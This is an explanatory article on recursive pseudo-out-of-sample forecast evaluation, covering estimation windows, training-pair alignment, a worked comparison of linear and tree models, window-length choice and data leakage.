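# Recursive pseudo-out-of-sample forecast evaluation: comparing linear and tree-based models on one error metric

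## What recursive pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation is

Recursive pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation is a way of comparing forecasting models on past data. A researcher picks a past date, fits each model to the observations available then, records its forecast, moves forward a period and repeats. The researcher then compares each model's forecasts with what happened. Economists use the method for series such as inflation, output growth and exchange rates. The method uses only the models' forecasts, so it can rank a linear regression against a random forest (an average of many decision trees) even though the two have no coefficients in common.

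Forecasts are evaluated this way because a close fit to the past is weak evidence about the future. A flexible enough model will fit almost anything. A decision tree that keeps splitting its data until every observation is in its own group reproduces the sample exactly, including the noise. Simple regressions have a milder form of the same problem. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined up to 43 variables from each of seven developed economies over 1959–99. Economists usually identify useful predictors with the Granger causality test, which checks whether one variable helps to predict another over the whole sample. Stock and Watson found that a significant result contained little or no information about whether the variable had been a reliable predictor. *Sliding simulation* proposed choosing among methods by their accuracy on data not used to fit them. On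 111 series from an earlier forecasting contest, the M-Competition, this approach beat the contest's best method by a large margin.

In most prediction problems the researcher can hold back data at random. In k-fold cross-validation, she shuffles the observations, divides them into k groups, and predicts each group with a model fitted to the rest. If she does this with a time series, the model that predicts 1994 may have 1995 in its training data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) lists this among the usual criticisms of random splits for time series, along with the correlation between neighbouring observations and the change in the task from forecasting to filling gaps. But it also cites a 2018 result by Bergmeir and co-authors that random splits work for a pure autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own past values alone,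 provided the model leaves no correlation in its errors. If some correlation remains, cross-validation makes the model look more accurate than it is. The researcher therefore has to check the errors before relying on a random split, which she doesn't have to do if she keeps the data in time order. The 2018 result also doesn't cover models with outside predictors such as interest rates.

### Notation and the three estimation schemes

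Suppose there are T observations of a series y, along with some predictors x. The *forecast origin* is the date t at which the researcher makes a forecast, using no data from after t. The *horizon*, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the outcome, so ŷₜ₊ₕ is the forecast of yₜ₊ₕ made at t. The *information set* is everything a forecaster could have known at the origin. If a statistical office later revised a figure, the information set includes only the version available at the origin.

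A *loss function* turns each forecast error into a penalty. The usual choice is the squared error, (yₜ₊ₕ − ŷₜ₊ₕ)², and an alternative is the absolute error. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and has the advantage of being in the same units as the series.

*R* is the number of observations before the first forecast, which makes R the first origin. The last usable origin is T − h, since a later one would have no outcome yet. Counting the origins from R to T − h gives the number of forecasts scored:

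P = T − R − h + 1

The notation varies. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) uses P for all T − R held-out observations and τ for h, and writes the number of forecasts as P − τ + 1, which is the same count.

The Stata tutorial *Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing* gives a small example using 273 quarters of US data, from the first quarter of 1948 to the first quarter of 2016. The first estimation sample is 218 quarters, which leaves 273 − 218 − 1 + 1 = 55 forecasts at a horizon of one quarter and would leave 52 at a horizon of one year. The tutorial compares two models for forecasting the change in inflation, one using only past changes in inflation and one that also uses unemployment. Their mean squared errors are 0.921 and 0.904, or RMSEs of about 0.960 and 0.951. The second model has the lower error, but the difference is small enough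 that it could easily be due to chance.

At each origin the researcher needs a rule for which observations to fit the models to. Econometricians distinguish three.

| Scheme | Observations used for the fit at origin t |
| --- | --- |
| Expanding window (the "recursive" scheme) | 1 to t |
| Rolling window | t − R + 1 to t |
| Fixed | 1 to R, whatever the origin |

The expanding window keeps every past observation. The rolling window drops the oldest observation each time it adds a new one, which makes the estimates less precise but helps if the distant past no longer resembles the present. Under the fixed scheme, the researcher estimates the model only once but still uses the latest predictor values at each forecast origin.

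When the horizon is longer than one period, it is easy to misidentify the most recent usable training example. At origin t the newest known outcome is yₜ, so the newest complete training example pairs yₜ with xₜ₋ₕ, the predictors from h periods earlier. An example that started from xₜ would need yₜ₊ₕ, which is the value the researcher wants to forecast.

A forecaster wants to know the expected loss of the forecast she is about to make at T with today's data. She can't calculate this directly because the outcome does not exist yet. Clark and McCracken present the average loss over the P earlier origins as an estimate of it, made by applying at each past date the same methodology she proposes to apply now. The methodology stays the same, but under an expanding window the coefficients differ from one origin to the next, and the whole shape of a tree may differ too. The score therefore evaluates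 a procedure for producing forecasts rather than a single fitted equation.

### How regressions and trees produce a forecast

Linear and tree-based models can start from the same table, in which each row holds the predictors known at one date and the outcome h periods later. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the rows for an autoregression with p lags and a horizon of one. Each row contains p + 1 consecutive observations, with the first p as predictors and the last as the target, and the next row starts one period later.

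Least squares fits a weighted sum of the predictors to this table. With one predictor, it finds the intercept b₀ and slope b₁ that minimise the sum of (yₛ₊ₕ − b₀ − b₁xₛ)² over the rows available at the origin. The forecast is then b₀ + b₁xₜ, the height of the fitted line at the predictor's latest value. Each additional predictor adds a term. Unless the researcher adds a curved term or an interaction, a predictor has the same effect whatever the predictors' values. If a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the forecast by 0.3, it does so whether unemployment starts at 4% or at 10%.

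A regression tree divides the rows into groups and forecasts with group averages. The fitting algorithm tries splitting the rows in two at every threshold of every predictor, and keeps the split that gives the smallest total squared distance between the outcomes and their group means. It then repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a limit on depth or group size. To forecast, the researcher uses the latest predictor values to follow the splits to a group, then takes that group's average outcome. Suppose a tree has a single split, at unemployment of 6%, and growth averaged 0.4% after quarters above that level and 2.1% after the others. Its forecast is always one of those two numbers. A deeper tree can produce more distinct forecasts and can represent interactions that the researcher did not specify, such as an interest rate that matters only when unemployment is high.

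A single tree is unstable because changing a few observations can alter an early split and everything below it. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the forecasts of hundreds of trees, which are typically deep. Each tree is grown independently on a random resample of the rows and considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split, so that their errors differ. The resampling respects the time order as long as it draws only on rows complete by the origin. Boosting builds its trees in sequence. It starts with a constant, usually the mean outcome, fits a small, typically shallow tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the forecast. It then fits the next tree to the errors that still remain, so each tree depends on all the earlier ones.

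Trees and forests forecast with averages of past outcomes, so unlike a linear regression, they cannot extend a trend above the highest value in their training data. Hewamalage et al. illustrate the general problem with a steadily rising series that several machine-learning models, given the raw data, fail to follow upward. A common remedy is to forecast the change in the series instead of its level. Hewamalage et al. complain that some authors treat this as a special advantage of traditional models, though anyone can do it before fitting any model.

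### Words that mislead

Econometricians use "recursive" to mean that the estimation window expands. In machine learning, the word more often refers to a way of forecasting several periods ahead, in which the researcher fits a one-step model, treats its forecast as data, and uses it to forecast the following period. Economists tend to call that an iterated forecast. The alternative is a direct forecast, for which the researcher fits a separate model to outcomes h periods ahead, as in the table above. Stock and Watson note that iterated forecasts are more efficient in large samples if the one-step model is correct, while direct forecasts are less affected if it is wrong. A recursive evaluation, in the econometric sense, can use direct forecasts.

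The term "rolling" is even more confusing. In a rolling *origin*, the forecast date moves forward, while in a rolling *window*, the start of the estimation sample moves too. A recursive evaluation always has a rolling origin but never a rolling window. Even so, the Stata command that produces recursive forecasts is called `rolling`, with an option called `recursive`. "Fixed" is also confusing, because the fixed scheme described earlier still moves its origin, whereas a fixed-origin evaluation makes all its forecasts from one date. The main argument against fixed-origin evaluation, given in *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025), is that one outlier or sudden shift in level can put a poor model ahead of a better one.

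Similar procedures go by other names in other fields. Time-series cross-validation is the same idea, and as Hewamalage and colleagues use the term, it also allows the researcher to skip origins. In prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation, researchers who work on data streams test the model on each new observation and then add that observation to its training data. In finance, backtesting often means replaying a trading strategy and counting its profits, so the score may not be a forecast error. Walk-forward testing, also from trading, usually means tuning a strategy on one stretch of data, testing it on the next, and then moving both stretches forward.

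### Simulated forecasts and real ones

The forecasts are called "pseudo" out-of-sample because nobody made them at the time. Clark and McCracken credit the term to Stock and Watson, who give the example of a researcher "forecasting" the first quarter of 1990. She estimates her model on data through the last quarter of 1989, forecasts as she would have done then, and repeats the process for the next quarter. At each step, she must use only the same restricted data to choose among models, for example when choosing the number of lags.

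However, she still knows that a recession began in 1990, and she may have picked her candidate models from a literature that already took it into account. Her figures for 1989 are probably also today's revised ones. Forecasts published before the event have none of these defects, but they accumulate slowly. Collecting 55 quarterly forecasts takes almost fourteen years, and a method invented in 2001 has no published forecasts for 1990, so researchers simulate them instead.

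Hewamalage and colleagues place Armstrong and Grohman (1972) among the first to describe a rolling origin. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, Armstrong and Grohman forecast US domestic air travel for 1963 to 1968. They first forecast from 1962, then added each year's actual figure through 1967 and forecast the remaining years again, which gave 21 forecasts per method. The average error was 5.8% for their econometric model, 19.3% for an extrapolation of past growth and 28.1% for the expert judgment of the Federal Aviation Administration. They used a rolling window for the extrapolation, based on the latest ten years at each origin, and a fixed scheme for the econometric model, whose coefficients stayed the same.

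The agency had published its forecasts in advance, but Armstrong and Grohman made theirs afterwards, using an equation they had chosen partly by trial and error. They admit in a footnote that their forecasts were not "ex ante" in the strictest sense, but argue that they knew too little about air travel for later information to bias the results much. They may be right, but the most accurate model was also the one that hindsight could have influenced most.

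Eleven years later Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, re-estimated every model at every origin. Their monthly data ran from March 1973 to June 1981. They first fitted the models to data through November 1976, forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then added December and fitted them again. They called these "rolling regressions", but they describe adding months and don't mention dropping any, which sounds like an expanding window. In the notation above, T is 100 and R is 45, enough for 55 forecasts a month ahead and 44 a year ahead. Models built on money supplies, incomes and interest rates did no better than a random walk, which forecasts that the exchange rate will stay where it is. The random walk served as a *benchmark*, a simple forecast that others must beat.

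The economic models needed future values of their explanatory variables, and Meese and Rogoff deliberately broke the rule about the information set by supplying the true ones. This should have helped the models, which makes their poor forecasts more striking. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they replaced the estimated coefficients with a range of values from the economic literature. The models still forecast poorly up to a year ahead, which suggests that noisy estimation was not the main problem.

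*Should fixed coefficients be reestimated every period for extrapolation?* called re-estimation at every origin "now popular", citing Meese and Rogoff, but argued that it need not make forecasts more accurate. By 1998, Stock and Watson had used the procedure on a large scale. *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models for Forecasting Macroeconomic Time Series* applied 49 methods, including neural networks, to 215 US monthly series with "fully recursive" forecasts.

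Tashman (2000) complained that researchers had argued about which series and error measures to use but paid little attention to how to carry out out-of-sample tests, which made studies hard to replicate or compare. For a single series, he recommended rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and more than one test period. Few of the forecasting programs he reviewed implemented out-of-sample tests adequately, and general statistical packages and spreadsheet add-ins were especially weak.

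## Running the evaluation step by step

A researcher makes most of the decisions in a recursive evaluation before fitting any model, starting with what to forecast. "Output growth a year ahead" could mean growth in the fourth quarter from now or average growth over the next four quarters, and a model may forecast one well and the other badly. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) uses the average. Its target is (400/h) × ln(Qₜ₊ₕ/Qₜ), the annualized percentage growth in real GDP, Q, over the next h quarters.

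She then fixes the horizon, the loss function, the benchmark, the estimation scheme and the list of models. She also picks the first origin, R, late enough that every model has enough data. All the models have to forecast from the same origins. If one uses twelve monthly lags and starts forecasting a year after the others, its RMSE covers different months, and an unusually easy or difficult year can decide the ranking.

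The rest is a loop:

1. Set t = R.
2. Collect the training pairs that are complete at t, and the predictor values xₜ that the forecast will use.
3. Fit every model to those pairs, including the benchmark if it has anything to estimate. Choose any hyperparameters from the same pairs.
4. Put xₜ into each fitted model and store the forecast of yₜ₊ₕ, with the date of the origin and the date of the target.
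5. Move t forward one period and go back to step 2. Stop after t = T − h.
6. Match the forecasts to the outcomes, calculate each loss, and average the losses model by model.

Storing every forecast, rather than only a running total of squared errors, lets the researcher change the loss function, look at a recession separately, or test whether a difference in accuracy is statistically significant without refitting the models. Some researchers refit less often than every period to save computing time.

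The section *Nonstationarity II* of an online econometrics textbook runs such a loop in R. The model forecasts US GDP growth one quarter ahead from the last two quarters of growth and of the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The first fit uses data from 1981 through 2002 to forecast the first quarter of 2003. The loop then adds a quarter and refits, 40 times in all. The typical residual in the first regression is 2.39 percentage points, so forecast errors should be about that size if the relationship holds. The reported RMSE of the forecasts is 2.67.

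The code has two mistakes that are easy to make. It calculates the standard deviation of the errors but labels it as the RMSE. The standard deviation excludes the average error, which was −0.65 points because the forecasts were too high on average. Including it gives an RMSE of 2.71. The loop also appears to swap the two lags when it makes a forecast, so the coefficient on the latest quarter multiplies the value from the quarter before. R gives no warning in either case. Building the forecast row with the same code that builds the training rows helps prevent the second mistake.

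### Which training pairs exist at the origin

Step 2 is easy to get wrong when the horizon is longer than one period, because the last usable training pair, (xₜ₋ₕ, yₜ), starts h periods before the origin. Clark and McCracken, in their 2010 chapter, put this into the limits of the sum that least squares minimises. Under an expanding window the sum is

Σ (yₛ₊ₕ − g(xₛ, β))², for s = 1 to t − h,

where g is the model and β its coefficients.

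Suppose the data are quarterly, h is 4, and the origin is the fourth quarter of 2019. Publication delays aside, these are the candidate pairs around the cut-off:

| Predictors from | Outcome from | Usable at the origin? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 Q3 | 2019 Q3 | Yes |
| 2018 Q4 | 2019 Q4 | Yes (the last one) |
| 2019 Q1 | 2020 Q1 | No |
| 2019 Q2 | 2020 Q2 | No |
| 2019 Q3 | 2020 Q3 | No |
| 2019 Q4 | 2020 Q4 | No (this is the forecast itself) |

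Researchers usually build such a table by shifting the outcome column by four rows, so that each row holds the predictors for one quarter and the outcome a year later. If a researcher then trains the model on every row dated 2019 Q4 or earlier, she includes four outcomes from 2020, and the model learns from the pandemic data it is supposed to forecast. The mistake is easy to miss because each row carries the date of its predictors, not its outcome.

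She may notice that the last row contains the answer and drop only that row. Three bad rows remain, and they also contain much of the answer if the target is average growth, as in Inoue and colleagues. For example, the row dated 2019 Q3 holds average growth from 2019 Q4 to 2020 Q3, which shares three of its four quarters with the target. If quarterly growth rates were independent and equally variable, the two averages would have a correlation of 0.75.

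Software does not always keep outcomes that were unknown at the forecast date out of the training set. scikit-learn's *TimeSeriesSplit*, a Python tool that generates expanding training sets, has a `gap` setting that drops rows from the end of each one. The default of zero is right only when h = 1. If each row is dated by its predictors, a direct forecast needs a gap of h − 1. The tool also makes five splits by default, each with a long test block, so refitting every period requires setting the test size to 1 and the number of splits to P.

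Calhoun's R function `recursive_forecasts` has no setting for a gap. To forecast row 11 under the expanding scheme, it fits the model to rows 1–10. This is fine if the outcome in row 10 is known when row 11 is forecast, but wrong if the researcher has already shifted the outcome a year ahead.

Researchers also count the size of a rolling window in two ways. Clark and McCracken keep R training pairs, while Inoue and colleagues keep the latest R observations, which yield only R − h complete pairs. For a year-ahead forecast from a 40-quarter window, the first method gives 40 pairs and the second gives 36. Neither uses data from after the forecast origin, but a study that doesn't say which it used is harder to reproduce.

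### An example with eight observations

The whole procedure fits in a small table with eight periods, one predictor x, and a horizon of one. Each row shows the value of x that the forecaster knew just before that row's outcome, so each row is already an aligned training pair. R is 4 and the window expands. The three models are the historical mean, a least-squares line, and a tree with a single split.

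| Period | x | Outcome y | Mean forecast | Line forecast | Tree forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3.80 | 6.27 | 6.00 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 4.00 | 4.89 | 5.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 4.29 | 8.85 | 5.75 |
| RMSE, periods 5–7 | | | 1.47 | 1.27 | 0.84 |
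| RMSE, periods 5–8 | | | 2.68 | 1.10 | 1.78 |

At the first origin, the researcher has four pairs. Least squares gives the line 0.4 + 1.2x, with an R-squared of 0.90. The tree splits at x = 3 and fits perfectly, because both outcomes below the split are 2 and both above it are 6. In period 5, x is 1. The line gives 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.60, the tree gives 2.00, and the mean of the four earlier outcomes is 4.00. The actual outcome is 3.

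The researcher now adds the pair (1, 3) and refits the models. The line flattens to about 1.12 + 1.03x. The tree keeps its split, but the average of its lower group rises to 2.33. Since x is 5 in period 6, the tree's forecast comes from the upper group and is still 6.00. She repeats these steps twice more.

The tree has been closer than the line in all three forecasts so far and is clearly ahead. In period 8, x rises to 8, though no earlier value was above 5. A tree cannot extrapolate, so its forecast is the average of the upper group, 5.75. The line continues upward to 8.85, very close to the outcome of 9. The tree's squared error in that period makes up 83% of its total, and the line is now ahead.

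The line's lead depends on the last outcome, the only one observed when x is large, so it doesn't show that the line is a better model in general. Had the relationship levelled off and that outcome been 6 instead of 9, the line's RMSE would have been 1.80 and the tree's 0.74. Switching to the mean absolute error wouldn't help much here, as the line is still ahead, at 0.98 to 1.40. The researcher can see the problem by reading down a column of four forecasts, but with 200 she would have to plot the errors by date, which is another reason to store them.

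A misaligned training set tends to favour flexible models. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the pair for period 8 is mistakenly included in the training set used to forecast period 8. The line's forecast rises only from 8.85 to 8.94, while the one-split tree's forecast improves from 5.75 to 6.40. A tree with no limit on its splits would put x = 8 in a group of its own and forecast exactly 9, the actual value. A researcher who made this mistake at every origin could easily conclude that deep trees forecast better than regressions.

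### Expanding or rolling windows

Rerunning the example with a rolling window of four pairs raises the line's RMSE from 1.10 to 1.22 and the tree's from 1.78 to 1.83, because both models are fitted to fewer points. The mean's RMSE falls from 2.68 to 2.32, because the later outcomes are higher and a short average adjusts to them sooner. Any choice of window involves this trade-off between noise and bias.

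The trade-off is easiest to see for a series that fluctuates around a constant mean, which the researcher forecasts with an average of past values. Suppose the mean shifted after observation 80, by a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise, and she is now at observation 100. Her expected squared error has an unavoidable part, the variance of the noise, plus whatever her estimate of the mean adds to it. In units of that variance:

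- If she averages all 100 observations, sampling error adds 1/100. Four-fifths of the data come from before the shift, so the average is also off by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which adds 0.04. The total is 0.05.
- If she averages the last 20 observations, there is no bias, but sampling error adds 1/20, which is again 0.05.
- If she takes the midpoint of the two forecasts, the total falls to 0.03.

The midpoint does better because half the bias costs only a quarter as much once squared, and mixing in the long average also removes some of the short one's noise. Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, worked out the best mixture for linear regressions in general. Without a break, the expanding window is always best. With a single break, the best strategy in their framework is to combine the expanding-window forecast with a forecast from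 all the observations since the break. In the constant-mean case, the weight on the expanding-window forecast is

w = 1 / (1 + [b(t − b)/t] × Δ²/σ²),

where b is the last observation before the break, Δ is the size of the shift and σ² is the variance of the noise. In the example, b(t − b)/t is 16 and Δ²/σ² is 1/16, so w is one half. If the shift were twice as large, w would be 0.2. With several predictors the formula keeps its form, but a matrix expression for the size of the break relative to the estimation noise replaces Δ²/σ².

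Clark and McCracken then ran simulations to see how much of this gain remains when the forecaster doesn't know the date of the break. They generated 1,000 datasets of 200 observations, in which y depended on the previous values of y and x. The table below shows results for a severe break, in which the coefficient on lagged y fell from 0.3 to zero and the coefficient on x fell from 0.5 to zero, so the predictors stopped working. It gives average mean squared errors for observations 101 to 140 relative to those of the expanding window, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

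| Method | No break | Break at 60 | Break at 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling window, 20 observations | 1.159 | 1.011 | 0.945 |
| Rolling window, 40 observations | 1.056 | 0.925 | 0.889 |
| Best combination, break known | 1.000 | 0.898 | 0.860 |
| Best combination, break estimated | 1.011 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| 40-observation estimates shrunk toward the expanding-window ones | 1.003 | 0.960 | 0.953 |

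When the regression is stable, a window of 20 observations gives a larger expected forecast error than a longer window. Estimating k coefficients from n observations adds roughly kσ²/n to the expected squared error. The forecasting model has three coefficients, so estimation adds about 0.15σ² with 20 observations and about 0.03σ² with 100. Even after a severe break at observation 60, the window of 20 did slightly worse than using all available observations.

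When the break happened at observation 80, having to estimate it eliminated about half the gain. Most of the difficulty was in detecting and dating the break. Forecasts that used the true date and an estimated size were almost as good as those that used the true date and size.

The last row of the table shows a more cautious method, which uses a standard Bayesian formula to pull the coefficients of the 40-observation window toward those of the expanding window. If the predictors are equally variable in both samples, the expanding-window estimates get a weight of t/(t + R), where t is the total number of observations and R is the length of the rolling window. With 120 observations and a window of 40, that weight is three quarters. The average gain after a break is smaller than that of the plain rolling window but more dependable. With the break at 80, the shrunken estimates beat the expanding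 window in 95.7% of the datasets, compared with 83.6% for the plain 40-observation window.

Clark and McCracken also tried the methods on real data in twelve applications: US output growth, inflation, unemployment, interest rates, stock returns and the dollar–Swiss franc exchange rate, plus output growth in the six other G7 countries. They scored one-step forecasts separately for roughly 1976–89 and 1990–2003, giving 24 comparisons. A rolling window of ten years (six for the exchange rate) had a lower RMSE than the expanding window in 10 of them. Its results could vary widely between periods even for one series. For the three-month interest rate, it was 2.7% worse in the first period and 25% better in the second. The shrunken version was better in 16 of the 24 comparisons and never more than 0.9% worse.

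An expanding window is a sensible default for macroeconomic series, despite much evidence that their relationships change. It is also the convention in macroeconomics, whereas finance tends to use rolling windows. Clark and McCracken suggest this may simply be because financial series are often much longer, so discarding data matters less.

Another option is to start the expanding window after a known break. *Nonstationarity II* begins its sample in 1981 because a test for a break at an unknown date pointed to the end of 1980, with a statistic of 6.65 against a 1% critical value of 6.02. But the test used data through 2012, which a forecaster in 2003 did not have. An evaluation that simulates real-time forecasting would repeat the test at each forecast origin, using only data up to that date.

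### Choosing the length of the window

Researchers often set the rolling window by habit, commonly at ten years. Inoue and colleagues derive a length from the data instead. They assume that the coefficients drift smoothly over time and do not jump. A fit to the last R observations then estimates something like the average of the coefficients over the window, which lags behind their current values. The lag grows in proportion to R/T and the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√R. Leaving out constants, the squared error from estimation is about

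1/R + R²/T².

Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero makes R³ proportional to T², so the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3). If the sample is eight times as long, the best window is four times as long. The window's actual length also depends on constants omitted here, which vary with how fast the coefficients drift.

The researcher chooses the window length R by comparing forecasts. Ideally, she would pick the R whose forecast is closest to the one she would make if she knew the current coefficients. Because she doesn't know them, she estimates them with a regression in which each coefficient can change linearly over time, and uses the estimated values at the end of the sample. She then picks the R whose forecast is closest to the one based on these estimates.

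To apply the method, the researcher first tests whether the coefficients have been constant. If the test does not reject constancy, she uses the whole sample. Otherwise she searches for a window length R between 1.5 × T^(2/3) and an upper limit of 4, 5 or 6 times T^(2/3). With 200 observations and the lowest upper limit, R ranges from about 51 to 137.

In simulations by Inoue and colleagues, forecasts made directly from straight-line estimates worked well one period ahead but tended to do poorly two periods ahead. They chose the window for these forecasts by another method.

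The simulations covered 22 processes with 5,000 samples each, at sample sizes of 100 and 200. The two-step method did very well when the coefficients drifted smoothly. It also did almost as well as the best existing methods after a single sudden break, although it was not designed for that case. When the coefficients were constant, it did only slightly worse than using the full sample, because the test wrongly rejects constancy only about 5% of the time.

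The results on real data were more mixed. Inoue and colleagues forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014 with a range of predictors, and compared the window their method chose with a fixed one of 40 quarters. The chosen window often did better for output growth, by 1.3 to 7.7%, but rarely did for inflation at short horizons. They attribute the difference to the coefficients, which appeared unstable in the output equations and stable in the inflation ones. The method also did less well in the recession of 2007–09, perhaps because of a single outlier. The benchmark was another rolling window, so the gains don't show that the method would have beaten an expanding one.

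All these methods need some data from after a change before they can respond to it. Standard break tests typically assume that the last 5 to 15% of the sample contains no break, according to Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011, *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*). In 200 quarters of data, that is the last two and a half to seven and a half years. They therefore looked at methods that don't try to detect breaks, such as forecasting with every possible window length and averaging the results.

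They analysed a series whose mean changes with probability p in each period, by an amount with variance σᵤ². In large samples, the extra squared error from outdated data is about Tpσᵤ²/3 for the expanding window, mpσᵤ²/3 for a rolling window of m observations, and 7Tpσᵤ²/54 for the average over all windows. With T = 200 and m = 40, these come to 67, 13 and 26 times pσᵤ². The rolling window does best of the three when the mean keeps shifting like this. But in simulations with a wider range of breaks, averaging helped in many cases and did little harm when changes were small or rare. Eklund and colleagues found similar results in a large set of British and American macroeconomic series.

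Averaging over windows is practical when the comparison includes trees, because it only requires forecasts. Shrinking one set of coefficients toward another is impossible for a random forest, which has no coefficients. However, the optimal averaging weights that Clark and McCracken derived assume a linear regression, so a researcher who averages a forest's expanding-window and rolling-window forecasts has no formula for the weights.

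The best window may also differ between a regression and a forest. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a researcher should choose the model and the window together. A flexible model needs more data to keep its estimates stable, so it has to use older data, from when conditions may have been different. The paper's example is a mostly linear relationship with a small wave and a slope that moves by η each period. Ignoring constants, the best window is η^(−1/2) for a line and η^(−3/5) for a flexible smooth curve, which is 100 and about 250 periods if η is 0.0001.

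Their evidence comes from the returns on 17 US industry portfolios between 1990 and 2016. They fitted a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) to the latest 64 months, a random forest to the same 64 months, and a second forest to all the data since 1987. In each of the three recessions, the short-window regression beat the full-history forest in more than half of the industries. That comparison changes both the model and the window, and their effects can't be separated without a full-history regression, which was not included. The two forests differ only in their windows, though, and in several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, the short-window forest was more accurate in at least half of the industries.

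A researcher who gives every model the same window may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. She can enter each model twice, once with each kind of window, or choose a window for each model at every origin from the data then available. Capponi and colleagues extend the second approach by choosing the model and window together, comparing pairs of candidates on recent data and eliminating the losers. Their procedure had an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.049 (measured against a forecast of zero), 14% higher than the best fixed-window alternative, with the largest gains in recessions.

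## Keeping later information out of earlier forecasts

*Leakage* is any use, direct or indirect, of information from after the forecast origin. Ending the training rows at the right date keeps later outcomes out of a forecast, but later information can still enter through the values in those rows or the choice of model. Leakage usually makes forecasts look more accurate than they would have been at the time, and it can help some models more than others.

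Leakage is hard to spot in a recursive evaluation. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that every outcome is supposed to move from the test data to the training data as the origin advances, so the code can't keep the two permanently apart. Users often have to trust whoever wrote the software. One check is to pick an origin, overwrite everything dated after it with random numbers, and rerun the whole program from the raw data with the same random seed. If the forecast from that origin changes, later information has leaked into it. This check finds faults in the code, but it can't detect later information that was already in the raw data, such as revised figures, or that influenced the researcher's choice of models.

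### Calculations on the full sample

Many leaks happen before the loop starts, when the researcher prepares the whole dataset at once. Hewamalage and colleagues give four examples: normalising, smoothing, decomposing a series into trend and season, and extracting summary features.

Scaling is the mildest way for later information to enter an earlier forecast. Standardising a predictor means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If both are calculated from the full sample, the scaled value for 1990 depends on data from 2020. This makes no difference to least squares with an intercept, because the coefficients adjust to offset the scaling, or to a tree, because splits depend only on the order of a predictor's values. It does change a ridge regression, because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficients. The researcher can avoid this by calculating the mean and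 standard deviation from the training rows at each origin and applying them to the forecast row.

Smoothing can do much more damage. Suppose y is pure noise and the predictor is a centred three-period average, (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ + yₜ₊₁)/3. A third of the next outcome, yₜ₊₁, is included in the average, which has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with that outcome. A regression on the average therefore seems to explain a third of the variance of a series that nobody can forecast. If the regression also includes yₜ and yₜ₋₁, it can recover the outcome exactly, as three times the average minus the other two values. A tree can only approximate that sum in steps, so this leak favours the linear model, whereas the misaligned rows in the earlier example favoured deep trees. Using an average of the latest three values, yₜ₋₂ to yₜ, avoids the problem.

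Standard seasonal adjustment programs estimate the usual effect of each month from both earlier and later years, so the adjusted figure for December 2007 depends partly on December 2008. To keep later data out of a forecast, the researcher can adjust the raw series again at each origin, or use the adjusted figures that the statistical office had published by then.

Researchers with a hundred or more predictors often condense them into a few *factors*, weighted averages that capture as much of the predictors' shared movement as possible. Weights estimated from the full sample leak later information into earlier forecasts, such as which predictors moved together in a crisis that had not yet happened. The researcher should estimate the weights again at each forecast origin, using only the data available then, and recalculate each factor's whole history with them. Appending only the newest value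 to the old history may create false jumps, because a factor's sign and scale are arbitrary and can change between origins.

Selecting predictors on the full sample is probably the most misleading of these mistakes, because every later step can be correct. Suppose there are 100 observations and 100 candidate predictors, all of them noise. The strongest will have a correlation of about 0.27 with the outcome. If a researcher picks that predictor and then runs a correct recursive evaluation on the second half of the sample, the correlation there will also average about 0.27, because the second half helped to select it. If she had picked the predictor using only the first half, the expected correlation in the second half would be zero. Predictors and hyperparameters should therefore be chosen again at each forecast date, using only the data available then.

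Hindsight can also guide the choice of candidates before any code runs, for example if a researcher evaluating forecasts for 2008 includes credit conditions because of papers written after the financial crisis. One sign is an accuracy gain that comes almost entirely from the episode that made the predictor famous. She can reduce the problem by starting from a broad list of series that forecasters followed at the time, letting a fixed rule choose among them at each origin, and reporting every model she tried. Some hindsight will remain, because she also used it to choose the rule and the types of model. The most convincing check is the model's accuracy on data from after it was first published.

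### Publication delays and misaligned series

Datasets usually date a figure by the period it describes, not the day it was published. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) gives the example of US real GDP in the first quarter of 2022. The Bureau of Economic Analysis published its first estimate on 28 April, so a forecaster at the end of March did not have it, though she did have that day's interest rates. If every column of a macroeconomic dataset ends in the same month, the researcher has probably ignored such delays. To account for them, she records the release date of every figure and defines each forecast origin as a calendar day. The no-change benchmark must also use these release dates, since it can only repeat the latest published value.

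Delays matter at short intervals too. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for users who work from nine to five, it is effectively a same-day forecast.

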